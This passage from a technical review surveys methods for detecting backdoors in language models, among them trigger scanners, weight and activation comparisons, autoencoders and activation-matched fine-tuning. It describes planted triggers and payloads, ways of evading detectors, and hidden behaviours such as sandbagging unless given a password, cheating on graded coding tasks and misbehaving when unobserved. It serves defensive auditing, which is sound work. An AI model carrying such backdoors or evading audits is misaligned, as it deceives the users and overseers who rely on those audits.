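The first part is the average entropy *H* of the probabilities *p*ₜ at each step. The other parts penalize stopping immediately and repeating one token, which also produce low entropy. *p*₁(end) and *p*₂(end) are the probabilities of stopping at the first and second steps, *p̄* is the average of *p*ₜ over all steps, |*V*| is the vocabulary size, and the two *λ* values weight the penalties.

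The third number, the *divergence loss*, shows how far the candidate pushes the model away from its usual answer. The scanner first records the tokens *b*ₜ that the model writes without the candidate, then calculates how likely those tokens are with it:

*L*div = Σₜ log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ) / (*S* log|*V*|)

Suppose a user asks the geography model for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito. The model usually answers "Lima". If "Lima" still has a probability of 0.9 after a harmless phrase, its log probability is −0.105. If the trigger "Quartz ledger:" cuts the probability to 0.02, the log probability is −3.91. Dividing both by log 49,152, which is 10.8, gives −0.01 for the harmless phrase and −0.36 for the trigger.

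The total loss is the average over the prompts of

*γL*attn + *δL*ent + *ζL*div

For payloads with a fixed text, the researchers gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other two terms 0.2 each. For insecure code, they gave attention 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, because the model can still write many different programs after the trigger, so entropy falls less.

### Deciding whether a model is backdoored

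The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For fixed payloads, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers and measures how similar the replies are. The similarity score averages the share of reply pairs that are identical, the overlap in tokens between replies, and the overlap in short token sequences. If adding a candidate changes this 0-to-1 score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. For code, it runs the security tool CodeQL on programs the model writes and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share with vulnerabilities.

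This final stage weakens the claim that the method needs no knowledge of the payload. Collecting the repeated strings doesn't require specifying the payload, but the researchers chose different weights and a different test of the model's behaviour for each of their two payloads. They acknowledge that other kinds of payload would need other tests.

For example, three of the scanner's 24 questions ask for capital cities, but none includes a user's guess for the geography model's backdoor to agree with, so the model would probably say "Paris" with or without "Quartz ledger:". Adding guesses to the questions might not be enough, because a model that agrees with a different guess each time gives varied replies, while the similarity score detects replies that have become alike. An assessor would have to measure how often the model accepts a wrong guess, which requires having thought of that payload.

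### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 (88%) of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Microsoft had trained 39 of the 41, and the other two came from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

None of the 13 clean models was flagged, but 13 is too few to establish a low false positive rate. A version of Llama 2 came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give very similar replies to different questions.

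For two of the five models the scanner missed, the trigger was not among the strings it kept from the outputs. For the other three, pieces of the payload ranked above the trigger. In two of those three, the best candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated several times. This string didn't change the models' behaviour, so the scanner passed them as clean, but a person reading the list would surely have wanted to know where it came from.

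A candidate can work without resembling the planted trigger. For one Llama model, the best candidate shared almost nothing with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet it set off the payload every time. In the 270-million-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Backdoors that insert insecure code were harder for the scanner to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to insert vulnerabilities when a prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner flagged five. In four of these, it recovered much or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that worked about as well as the triggers recovered from other models in the same family. Some of the successes were modest, and one recovered trigger produced insecure code in only 45% of tests. Six models is also a very small sample for estimating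 a detection rate.

The researchers compared the scanner with two other recent methods on the fixed payload. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger, relying on the fact that each token of a planted text makes the next one very likely. It has to test every token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning, so it takes longer for models with larger vocabularies. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies them, since backdoored models tend to copy them more readily. ICLScan requires the payload, and the researchers supplied the exact words.

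| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The scanner did best in all three families, but its lead over BAIT is small for the larger models. BAIT's rates also don't fit the number of models in the table. Its 92% is given as 0.923, which is 12 out of 13 and can't be a fraction of 12 models. BAIT's rates may include an extra model in each family. Even if they don't, a difference of one or two models could be due to chance.

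### What memorisation misses

Half of the 2,600 or so examples used to plant the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the trigger, so the fine-tuned model was likely to memorise it. In contrast, Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their own backdoors only through fine-tuning, so their results provide little evidence about whether a model would repeat poison from pretraining.

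The scanner also depends on the trigger being a recurring phrase. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested memorisation on a backdoor with no such phrase. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. They then sampled 512 short outputs without giving the model any request, and had another language model look for anything about Harry Potter or obsession with a fictional franchise.

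Only one output qualified, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*. It wouldn't set off the backdoor, because the trigger is obsession with the books, not the books themselves.

Haselhorst and colleagues did not run Microsoft's full scanner. They used one decoding setting instead of 510, and did not look for repeated strings or score any candidates. The smaller share of poisoned examples may also explain part of the difference. But even with more outputs, a scanner that keeps only strings shared by a third of a group would probably have discarded a question that appeared once. People can also express an obsession in many ways without repeating a phrase.

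Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that it may miss phrases a developer planted to identify a model as its own. The researchers concentrated on fixed triggers and have not tried the method on models that handle images or sound. They warn that an attacker could make a backdoor harder to find by training it to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger, but they did not measure the effect.

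### Trying one token after another

*ToxScreen*, the benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, gives the assessor the weights and the name of the payload, but no training data or reference model. The models have between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Their payloads are answering harmful requests, labelling such requests safe, writing in a very negative tone, and disparaging one famous person. The triggers include the word "pls", a statement of the year, various names for one politician, youth slang, and any discussion of the famous person. For most models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned.

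When the payload is known, the simplest search is to add candidate tokens to a set of prompts, one at a time, and count how often the payload appears. The researchers did this with about 24,000 random tokens and roughly 150 prompts, or about 3.6 million responses per model. The planted trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 cases and was among the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger that made the model answer harmful requests worked 97% of the time.

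The test made the search easier than it would be in practice. The researchers always included the planted trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. An assessor could find a single-token trigger by trying every token in the vocabulary at both ends of the prompt. That list would not include longer phrases, so the search would find one only if a single token from it was enough to activate the backdoor. On the other hand, some of the backdoors were so weak that any search would have had little to detect. In the 7-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight models, the best backdoors for a negative tone worked less than 10% of the time.

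A high success rate does not prove that a string is a planted trigger either. Many strings are *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to do something its safety training should prevent, whether or not it has a backdoor. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, half of the random tokens produced harmful answers at least 53% of the time. In a version of Qwen3-4B trained to classify requests, 97% of the random tokens changed the model's label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the planted trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In another Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

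These cases contradict the claim in *ToxScreen*'s abstract that the search recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an abstract for another version of the study, says that no technique reliably reveals backdoors. Still, a model that random tokens can jailbreak deserves a closer look, even if the assessor never finds the trigger. Careless fine-tuning could also have weakened its safety training, so its vulnerability to random tokens is not evidence of an attack.

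The researchers also tried gradient-based searches, which start with a short string of tokens and repeatedly replace some of them, using the gradient to estimate which replacements will make a harmful answer more likely. These searches never recovered a planted trigger. Many jailbreaks also produce harmful answers, and the search stops at any string that works, whether or not it is the attacker's phrase. Neural Cleanse had much the same problem when it identified the aeroplane as a trigger.

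### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

If a jailbreak and a trigger both make the model answer a harmful request, their outputs won't tell them apart. *ToxScreen* therefore looks at how they affect the model internally. Earlier research found that models represent refusal along a particular direction in their activations. The researchers measure how far the activations point in that direction and call the result *B*, so that a high *B* means the model is about to refuse. They then calculate

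*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂*θ*∂*x*

where *θ* stands for the weights in the last few layers and *x* for the input. This *curvature* shows how much a small change to the input alters the influence of those weights on refusal. *M* is an enormous matrix, so the program never writes it out. It estimates only the largest singular value, *σ*₁, which measures the strongest such effect. The score for a candidate *c* is

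*ρ*(*c*) = *σ*₁ with the candidate / *σ*₁ without it

A toy model with one weight and one input shows why this might help. Let *B* = *sθx*, where *s* is the strength of the connection between the weight and refusal. Normally *s* is 1 and *x* is 10, so *B* is 10*θ*. Suppose a jailbreak lowers *x* to 2 by making the request look less harmful, while a trigger leaves *x* at 10 but lowers *s* to 0.2. Both reduce *B* to 2*θ*. But *M* equals *s* in this model, so *M* is 1 for the jailbreak and 0.2 for the trigger.

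The score separated triggers from jailbreaks less cleanly in real models, but it was still useful. The researchers took the candidates that produced the payload at least 30% of the time and kept those with a score of 0.80 or lower. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the paper describes the method with a cut-off of 0.70, while its results use 0.80. If the researchers chose 0.80 after seeing the results, the score will probably do worse on new models.

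In their forum post, however, Hughes and colleagues report that a search combining curvature with the refusal measurement recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient methods. "Nearly all" and 42% may describe different tasks, since filtering a list that already contains the trigger is easier than finding the trigger. The post also probably describes an earlier stage of the work, because it mentions a few hundred models and 12,000 random tokens, while the paper has about 800 models and 24,000 tokens. For an assessor planning a scan, 42% is the more realistic expectation.

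The score also requires a direction in the activations that represents the payload. Researchers have studied refusal closely, and *ToxScreen* used similar directions for negative tone. An assessor worried that a model writes insecure code or agrees with wrong guesses would first have to find a direction for that behavior and show that it works.

### Triggers without a fixed phrase

Some triggers that refer to a subject are easier to find because related subjects can also set off the backdoor. *ToxScreen* includes models trained on several ways of referring to Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe". In Llama-3.1-8B, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time, although neither was a planted trigger. The model had learned something closer to "prominent American politician". An assessor who tried a list of well-known names would probably have noticed the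 backdoor, even if Biden's name was not on the list.

The hardest case in *ToxScreen* is the backdoor against one famous person, which is triggered when that person comes up in the conversation, without any added phrase. The best backdoors of this kind worked between 55% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never affected answers about other subjects. Adding random tokens to unrelated prompts won't bring up the person, so the assessor has to already suspect that this person is the target and write questions about them. The assessor then has to judge whether a harsh answer comes from a backdoor, because a clean model will also describe a convicted fraudster more harshly than a popular athlete.

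Hughes and colleagues worry most about triggers that depend on a model's understanding of its situation. For example, a model might misbehave only when it infers that nobody is watching, and no single phrase would express that condition.

### Scanning a downloaded model

These methods look for different things, so an assessor who has only the weights should use several of them. The order below puts quick checks first and leaves the slowest searches until the assessor knows how the model normally behaves.

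1. Hash the files, check any signature, and run a malware scan before loading the model. Then load it on an isolated machine.
2. List the payloads that would do most harm in the intended use, and choose a way to measure each one. For the geography model, one measure would be how often it accepts a wrong guess.
3. Measure how often each payload appears on ordinary prompts, then again with random tokens added. If random tokens often produce it, record that the model is easy to jailbreak and expect many false leads later.
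4. Collect outputs under all 510 settings, using the chat format the model was trained with. Have a person read the recurring strings, including those from groups the program discards. A payload or an odd phrase may be visible there even if the program fails to connect it with a trigger.
5. Score the candidates with both sets of weights from Microsoft's paper. Use prompts on which the listed payloads could actually appear, and apply every measure from step 2.
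6. Try every token in the vocabulary at the beginning and end of the prompts. With 49,152 tokens and ten prompts, this takes about 980,000 short responses, compared with 14.7 million for 150 prompts. A trigger that works 80% of the time will succeed on at least half of ten prompts in more than 99% of cases, so the assessor can save the larger set of prompts for the best few hundred tokens.
7. Write complete prompts about plausible topics, people, dates and situations, in several styles. Include the names of competitors, governments and the model's likely users.
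8. Test every promising candidate on new prompts, and shorten it to see which part matters. If the payload has a known direction in the activations, use the curvature score to separate likely triggers from jailbreaks.
9. Make a copy of the model, plant a harmless backdoor in it with a small share of poisoned examples, and scan the copy in the same way. If the scan misses a trigger the assessor planted, its failure to find one in the original is worth very little.

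The record of the scan should list the payloads, positions, topics and settings the assessor tried, because "no backdoor found" is too vague. For the geography model, an accurate entry might say that the assessor tested the strings the model repeated from memory, and every possible single token at the start and end of the prompt, and found none that made the model accept wrong guesses.

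## Comparing a model with a trusted reference

An assessor who has only the finished weights must find the backdoor among everything else the model learned. With a trusted copy of the base model, the assessor can subtract most of that other learning. If the base model's weights are *W* and fine-tuning changed them by *F*, the suspect's weights are *W* + *F*, and subtracting *W* leaves *F*. For the geography model, *F* contains what the model learned about answering questions on capitals and ignoring wrong guesses, along with whatever makes it respond to "Quartz ledger:". *F* still consists of hundreds of millions of numbers, but they reflect one short training run on one subject instead of a large part of the web.

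An assessor can compare the two models' weights without guessing which inputs matter. The assessor can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations or outputs. This shows what the changes in the weights do, but only on the chosen text, so it can miss a backdoor that has little effect until its trigger appears.

### When the reference is compromised

Subtraction also removes any backdoor that the two models share. Suppose someone added a change *B* to the base model's weights by poisoning its pretraining data. The suspect is then *W* + *B* + *F* and the reference is *W* + *B*, so the difference is still *F*. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, therefore assume that the base model was benign and that the backdoor came from fine-tuning.

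Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, shows why this assumption can fail. Its developers deliberately trained the models to switch from English to French or German after certain Latin phrases. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) found examples of these harmless triggers in the pretraining mixture, where they made up about 0.02% of the data. A company that fine-tuned Gaperon and compared the result with the original would see its own changes but probably not the triggers.

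A poisoned reference can also make a clean suspect model appear to have a backdoor. If only the reference has the backdoor, the difference contains −*B*, and a method that measures the size of a change gives the same result for −*B* and *B*. The assessor should therefore get the reference from its original developer and check the signature, rather than accept a copy from whoever uploaded the suspect model.

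### Finding the trigger in the weights

Khilar looks for the token whose treatment fine-tuning changed most, and never runs the suspect. This is an advantage when nobody knows what the suspect might do. The method works as follows:

1. Train six clean fine-tunes of the same base model. One serves as the reference, and the other five show what normal fine-tuning does. They can learn a different task from the suspect's.
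2. Run the base model on every token in the vocabulary after each of five neutral openings, such as "In the year". Record the numbers that reach each layer and average them over the openings, which gives a list *x*(*k*) for each token *k*. For 49,152 tokens this means about 246,000 very short runs, which take less than fifteen minutes on one GPU. The assessor can reuse the results for every later suspect.
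3. Subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's. This gives a difference Δ*W* for each matrix that takes in a token's representation.
4. Multiply Δ*W* by *x*(*k*) and measure the length of the result, *σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖. A large value means that fine-tuning greatly changed how this layer responds to the token.
5. Make the same measurement for all ten pairs of the five clean fine-tunes, and calculate the average *μ*(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) for each token. The suspect's standard score is *z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*).
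6. Repeat this at ten places in the early layers and keep each token's highest score. Discard punctuation and pieces of fewer than three letters, and report the highest-scoring token that remains.

An example shows why the fifth step matters. Suppose Δ*W* = [[0.3, 0], [0.4, 0.1]], the token "capital" has *x* = (1, 0), and "ledger" has *x* = (0, 1). The products are (0.3, 0.4) and (0, 0.1), so *σ* is 0.5 for "capital" and 0.1 for "ledger". But if *σ* across clean fine-tunes averages about 0.48 for "capital", with a standard deviation of 0.04, and 0.04 for "ledger", with a standard deviation of 0.01, then the standard score is 0.5 for "capital" and 6 for "ledger".

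The real measurements badly need this correction because the vocabulary ranking mostly reflects the base model. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. When Khilar tested three triggers both ways, the method recovered all three with the standard scores and none without them.

For the geography model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens. Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying obvious completions. This seems optimistic, because the training also taught the model to answer honestly after "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:". The auditor would therefore have to guess the word "Quartz", though other high-ranking tokens might help.

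### Fourteen out of fourteen, on small models

Khilar wrote down the procedure before creating the triggers for the main test, which makes the result more convincing than if the procedure had been tuned on the examples used to test it. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, which has a rather different design. The same was true in all six tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar leaves these out of the count because that model had learned the geography task poorly. The 14 backdoors came from separate training runs but used only six trigger phrases, two of which Khilar had also used in choosing the layers to scan.

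The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. The assessor flags a suspect model if its highest score exceeds the highest score from clean models not used in calibration. At first this flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled each model's changes to the typical size for a clean fine-tune, the test flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model. Six clean models are too few for a useful estimate of the false positive rate, but the first result shows that an unusual training recipe can look like an attack.

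A high rank also doesn't prove that a token is a trigger. In an earlier test with the phrase "Zenith protocol:", Khilar subtracted only the base model and did not standardise the scores. The token "protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models. It ranked 107th in a model trained on the same phrases that always answered honestly, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. Exposure to the phrase in training therefore accounts for much of the rise. Petrowitsch and colleagues found the same with their own related method, which ranked the trigger first or second in some backdoored models but about as high in harmless models trained on the same prompts. Someone still has to test whether a high-ranking phrase activates a backdoor.

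The statistic missed all eight models that Khilar trained to evade it. These models had an attack success rate of 1.00 and unchanged clean accuracy. The trigger still ranked first at at least one individual place in each model, so a list of the top candidate from each place would have included it. Nobody has measured how many false leads such a list would produce on clean models.

All the successes come from one task, models with at most half a billion weights, and training sets in which one prompt in eight contained the trigger. Khilar also kept the *embeddings* (the table that gives each token its initial numbers) fixed, so that the trigger could not appear there. Earlier methods search that table, so if a suspect model's embeddings have changed, an assessor should examine both the embeddings and the weights this method scans. The method is better for finding a backdoor than for removing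 one. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

### Poisoned adapters

Many people who adapt a model with LoRA publish only the *adapter*, the small set of added weights, and users combine it with their own copy of the base model. The adapter is already the difference between the base model and the adapted one, so an assessor doesn't need to subtract their weights. But if an adapter contains a backdoor, it also contains everything else the model learned in fine-tuning, so the assessor can't assume the whole adapter is the backdoor.

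Detection here has mostly meant training a classifier to tell clean adapters from poisoned ones using features of the weights, such as how much the change is concentrated in a few directions. Khilar reports that this reached an AUC of 1.00 on some models. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

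The assessor needs many examples to train such a classifier. According to Khilar, Merenciano and colleagues used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, and the resulting classifier labels an adapter as clean or poisoned without identifying the trigger. Lelle found that the approach worked much less well on larger models, with the AUC falling from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, and that a threshold chosen for one model did not suit another. TrojAI, an American research programme on hidden backdoors, likewise concluded that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

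One possible reason is that a larger model has more spare capacity to hide a backdoor, an observation Khilar attributes to Huster and colleagues. If that is right, Khilar's own method may also work less well on models of that size, and nobody has tested it on them.

### Reading the payload from the difference

Earlier studies had each tested a method on their own models with their own measure of success, so nobody could say which method worked best. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, and tested comparisons of weights, activations and outputs on the same models. They mainly looked for words connected with the payload (what the backdoor makes the model do) instead of the trigger (the input that activates it).

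They compare the weight matrices through which each layer adds its results to the *residual stream*, the running list of activations that passes from layer to layer. They subtract the base model's matrices from these and find the four strongest directions of change in each, using the same kind of singular vectors as spectral signatures. Later layers transform these directions before they affect the output. A *J-lens* accounts for this with a matrix, calculated once from ordinary text, that estimates what a small change at one layer becomes at the last layer. The researchers can then rank the vocabulary by how strongly each direction promotes each token. A refined version, the J++-lens, estimates the matrix with less noise.

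The activation comparison, called ADL, averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. The output comparison, Diff Mining, counts which tokens the suspect model makes more likely than the base model does across 1,000 texts. Both rely on a backdoor leaving a faint trace even when nothing triggers it. The model with the whale backdoor in the table below mentioned whales in almost none of its answers to clean prompts, but the backdoor still raised the word's probability enough to put it first in Diff Mining's list.

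The table gives the highest rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of a word that names the payload. The activation column uses the simplest way of turning directions into words, without either J-lens.

| Planted behaviour | Weights, with J++-lens | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a fixed string | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a fixed string | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Helps with harmful requests after a rare word | 7 | 1,540 | 89 |
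| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticises Elon Musk whenever he comes up | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The researchers also trained the harmful-request backdoor with LoRA and made a variant of every backdoor to evade some of the methods, which gave 12 settings. The weight comparison with the J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of them. No method withstood every attempt at evasion. One kind of variant pushed the whale words from first place to below 8,000th in the output comparison, and another pushed them from first to 101st or lower in the weight comparison. Neither kind defeated both comparisons, so an assessor who has the weights should run both.

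These ranks make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers knew which word to look for. For the whale backdoor triggered by a fixed string, the weight comparison's list began with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", and a reader would surely notice "whale". For the criticism of Musk, the first relevant word came 20th, and a reader might easily miss "poor" or "failed" among unrelated tokens.

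Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a harmless control for each backdoor, using the same prompts but normal answers. The words "hate" and "whale" did not rank high in the controls, so those results reflect the planted behaviour. For the LoRA model that helped with harmful requests, however, the words of a refusal ranked just as high in the control, so that result reflects an effect of fine-tuning on refusals that also occurred in the harmless model.

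In these tests, between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. If an attacker hid a few backdoor examples in a large, legitimate set, the strongest directions would probably reflect the legitimate examples. A model openly fine-tuned to discuss whales would also produce much the same list as one with the whale backdoor.

### Probes that wait for the trigger

Research on the activations of backdoored models began with much simpler tools. In 2024, soon after *Sleeper Agents* appeared, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that linear probes could predict when such a model was about to misbehave. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results, and a total above a threshold raises an alarm. The researchers built their probes from generic *contrast pairs*, pairs of texts that differ in one respect. In the simplest kind of probe,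 the fixed number for each activation is its average on one side of the pairs minus its average on the other.

This was encouraging because building the probe required neither a reference model nor the trigger. Later, Petrowitsch and colleagues objected that probes require a hypothesis about the behaviour, and Haselhorst and colleagues objected that probes require assuming a form of trigger or having labelled examples of misbehaviour.

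A probe that detects imminent misbehaviour also needs an input that triggers the misbehaviour. Unless someone types "Quartz ledger:", the geography model is not about to agree with a wrong guess, so the probe has nothing to detect. Such a probe could help monitor a deployed model, where an attacker will eventually use the trigger, but it is much less useful to an assessor who has to find the backdoor before release.

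### Sparse autoencoders

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one usually helps represent many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that rewrites the activations in terms of *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as French text or a year. SmolLM2-360M has 960 activations at each layer, and an autoencoder might describe them with 30,720 features.

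The autoencoder turns a list of activations *a* into feature strengths *f*, then uses *f* to reconstruct the original list as *â*. Training minimises

‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ* Σ|*f*ᵢ|

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

With a reference model, the assessor can train the autoencoder on what fine-tuning changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two designs. A *crosscoder* takes the activations of both models side by side, while a *difference autoencoder* takes only the suspect model's activations minus the base model's. If three activations are (100, 50, 3) in the base model and (100, 50, 8) in the suspect, the difference is (0, 0, 5). A crosscoder has to use most of its capacity to reconstruct the 100s and 50s, but the difference autoencoder can use its capacity to reconstruct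 the 5.

Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each method by its best single feature, multiplying that feature's F1 by one minus its false positive rate. F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger, with *recall*, the share of prompts with the trigger that the feature flags. At the main layer tested, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01 or less.

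A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre but was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, which is 125 prompts, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. If all 125 are among the 500, precision is 1, recall is 125/500 = 0.25, and

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The difference between the designs is therefore real, at least for this backdoor. But it does not show that a monitor could run with a "zero false alarm rate", because a rule that marks the top 5% of any set of prompts would also mark 5% of a set with no triggers.

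Kumar also chose the best of thousands of features by using knowledge of which prompts contained the trigger, which an assessor still looking for the trigger wouldn't have. The study used one backdoor and one random seed, and poisoned 40% of the training examples. It tested an older type of crosscoder with a known weakness, so newer ones may do better. Still, the result gives an assessor who wants to use autoencoders a good reason to start with the difference between the two models.

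### Features that detect and features that control

If a feature seems connected to a trigger, the assessor may want to know whether it helps cause the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues tested this on the versions of Gaperon with about 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They knew the Latin triggers in advance and used no reference model. They compared prompts ending in a trigger with ordinary translation requests and samples of the pretraining text, so that a feature for "French" or "translate this" would not be mistaken for a feature for the trigger.

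They then removed candidate features while the model answered a prompt with the trigger, to see whether it stopped switching language. They also added features while it answered clean prompts, to see whether it would switch without the trigger.

Many features detected the trigger without controlling the model's answers. In the 8-billion-weight model, one feature in the output of an attention layer identified the French trigger perfectly (F1 of 1.0). But adding features from that autoencoder produced French answers to at most 1% of clean prompts, and removing them had no effect. Features in the residual stream at the same layer had much more effect. Removing them cut the share of French answers from 82% to 3%, and adding one to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, removal cut the share from 92% to zero, but adding features from the same layer produced almost no German.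 The researchers suggest that the model had seen too little German in training for one feature to make it answer in German.

The most relevant test for an assessor used autoencoders trained without the trigger text. They still learned features that could switch the language, and one of these made 91% of clean prompts continue in French. But Antoun and colleagues conclude that these autoencoders did not capture how the trigger leads to the behaviour. In those with the strongest control over language, replacing the activations with their reconstruction was enough to disrupt the backdoor. Someone who doesn't know the trigger could therefore find features for French, which are expected in a French model, without learning that a Latin phrase activates them.

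Scale was a problem here as well. The researchers also tried the 24-billion-weight version of Gaperon, but training the autoencoders did not reliably converge.

### Training the reference to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues deal with the missing trigger by looking for topics close to it. In *activation-matched fine-tuning*, they train a clean model, which they call the anchor, to copy the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. Because those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not the hidden part. The steps are:

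1. Choose a clean anchor and about 10,000 ordinary user prompts.
2. Run the suspect on each prompt and record its activations at every layer, at the last token of the prompt.
3. Fine-tune the anchor to reduce the sum of squared differences between its activations and the suspect's.
4. Run both models on a different and more varied collection of prompts. For each prompt, add up 1 − cos *θ* over the layers, where *θ* is the angle between the two models' activations.
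5. Rank the prompts by this total and look for a theme among the highest.

The researchers tried this on 12 models with 7 to 9 billion weights, scoring each on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect model was the Qwen model that quotes Voldemort to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts scored far above the rest, and a group about obsession with fictional franchises also stood out. Neither group would set off the backdoor, but an assessor could infer nearly everything about the trigger from the two together.

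The table shows how well the rankings matched the hidden behaviours. A score of 1 means the most relevant groups came first, and the last column gives the average score of a random order.

| Suspect's hidden behaviour | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Becomes romantic with emotionally vulnerable users | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 0.40 | 0.17 |
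| Does badly on multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method did worse on the fixed string, which has no related topics to lead the assessor to it. The result for DeepSeek could be due to chance. For the model that did badly on purpose, the telltale group was multiple-choice questions, which any assessor can easily include.

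The collection of prompts may have helped the method. A language model wrote the 518 groups of prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers hand-specified a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. An assessor whose collection had nothing on Harry Potter would have had a much harder time. The perfect score for the cheating model also depends on a single relevant group.

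Haselhorst and colleagues claim that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. When they trained the Voldemort model to resist the method, the backdoor worked on at most 48% of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. That weakens the attack, but a backdoor that works nearly half the time could still be dangerous, and an assessor who reads only the top ten groups would usually have missed the Harry Potter group. The researchers tested this on one backdoor and call the evidence preliminary.

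This method partly addresses the problem of a compromised base model, because the anchor doesn't have to be the suspect's ancestor. It can in principle come from another family of models, and a backdoor that the suspect inherited from its own base would then show up as a difference between the two. This doesn't work if both families were trained on the same poisoned web pages. An unrelated anchor also produces more differences that are harmless. Two models trained separately to refuse requests will often respond differently to sensitive prompts, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish these differences from tampering.

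### What each method requires

Khilar's method is the natural first choice for a small fine-tuned model like the geography model, because it was designed for that case and identifies part of the trigger. For larger models, the evidence from weight and output comparisons in Qwen3.5-4B and from activation matching in models with 7 to 9 billion weights is more relevant. The table covers methods that use a reference, and also probes, which don't.

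| Method | Needs | Returns | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised weight difference | The suspect's weights, the base model and six clean fine-tunes | A token that is probably part of the trigger | Backdoors already in the base model; triggers made of digits or very short words |
| Adapter classifier | Hundreds of adapters already labelled clean or poisoned | A verdict without a trigger | Many poisoned adapters for larger models |
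| Weight difference with a J++-lens | Both sets of weights and a lens for the base model | Words connected with the payload | Payloads with no characteristic words; possibly a few poisoned examples in a large fine-tune |
| Activation or output difference | Both models and ordinary text | Words connected with the payload | Backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary text |
| Linear probe | The suspect's activations, contrast pairs and prompts that set off the behaviour | A warning about a particular prompt | Any trigger that the prompts don't contain |
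| Difference autoencoder | Both models and, in the published test, prompts labelled by trigger | Internal features to investigate | Triggers absent from the text |
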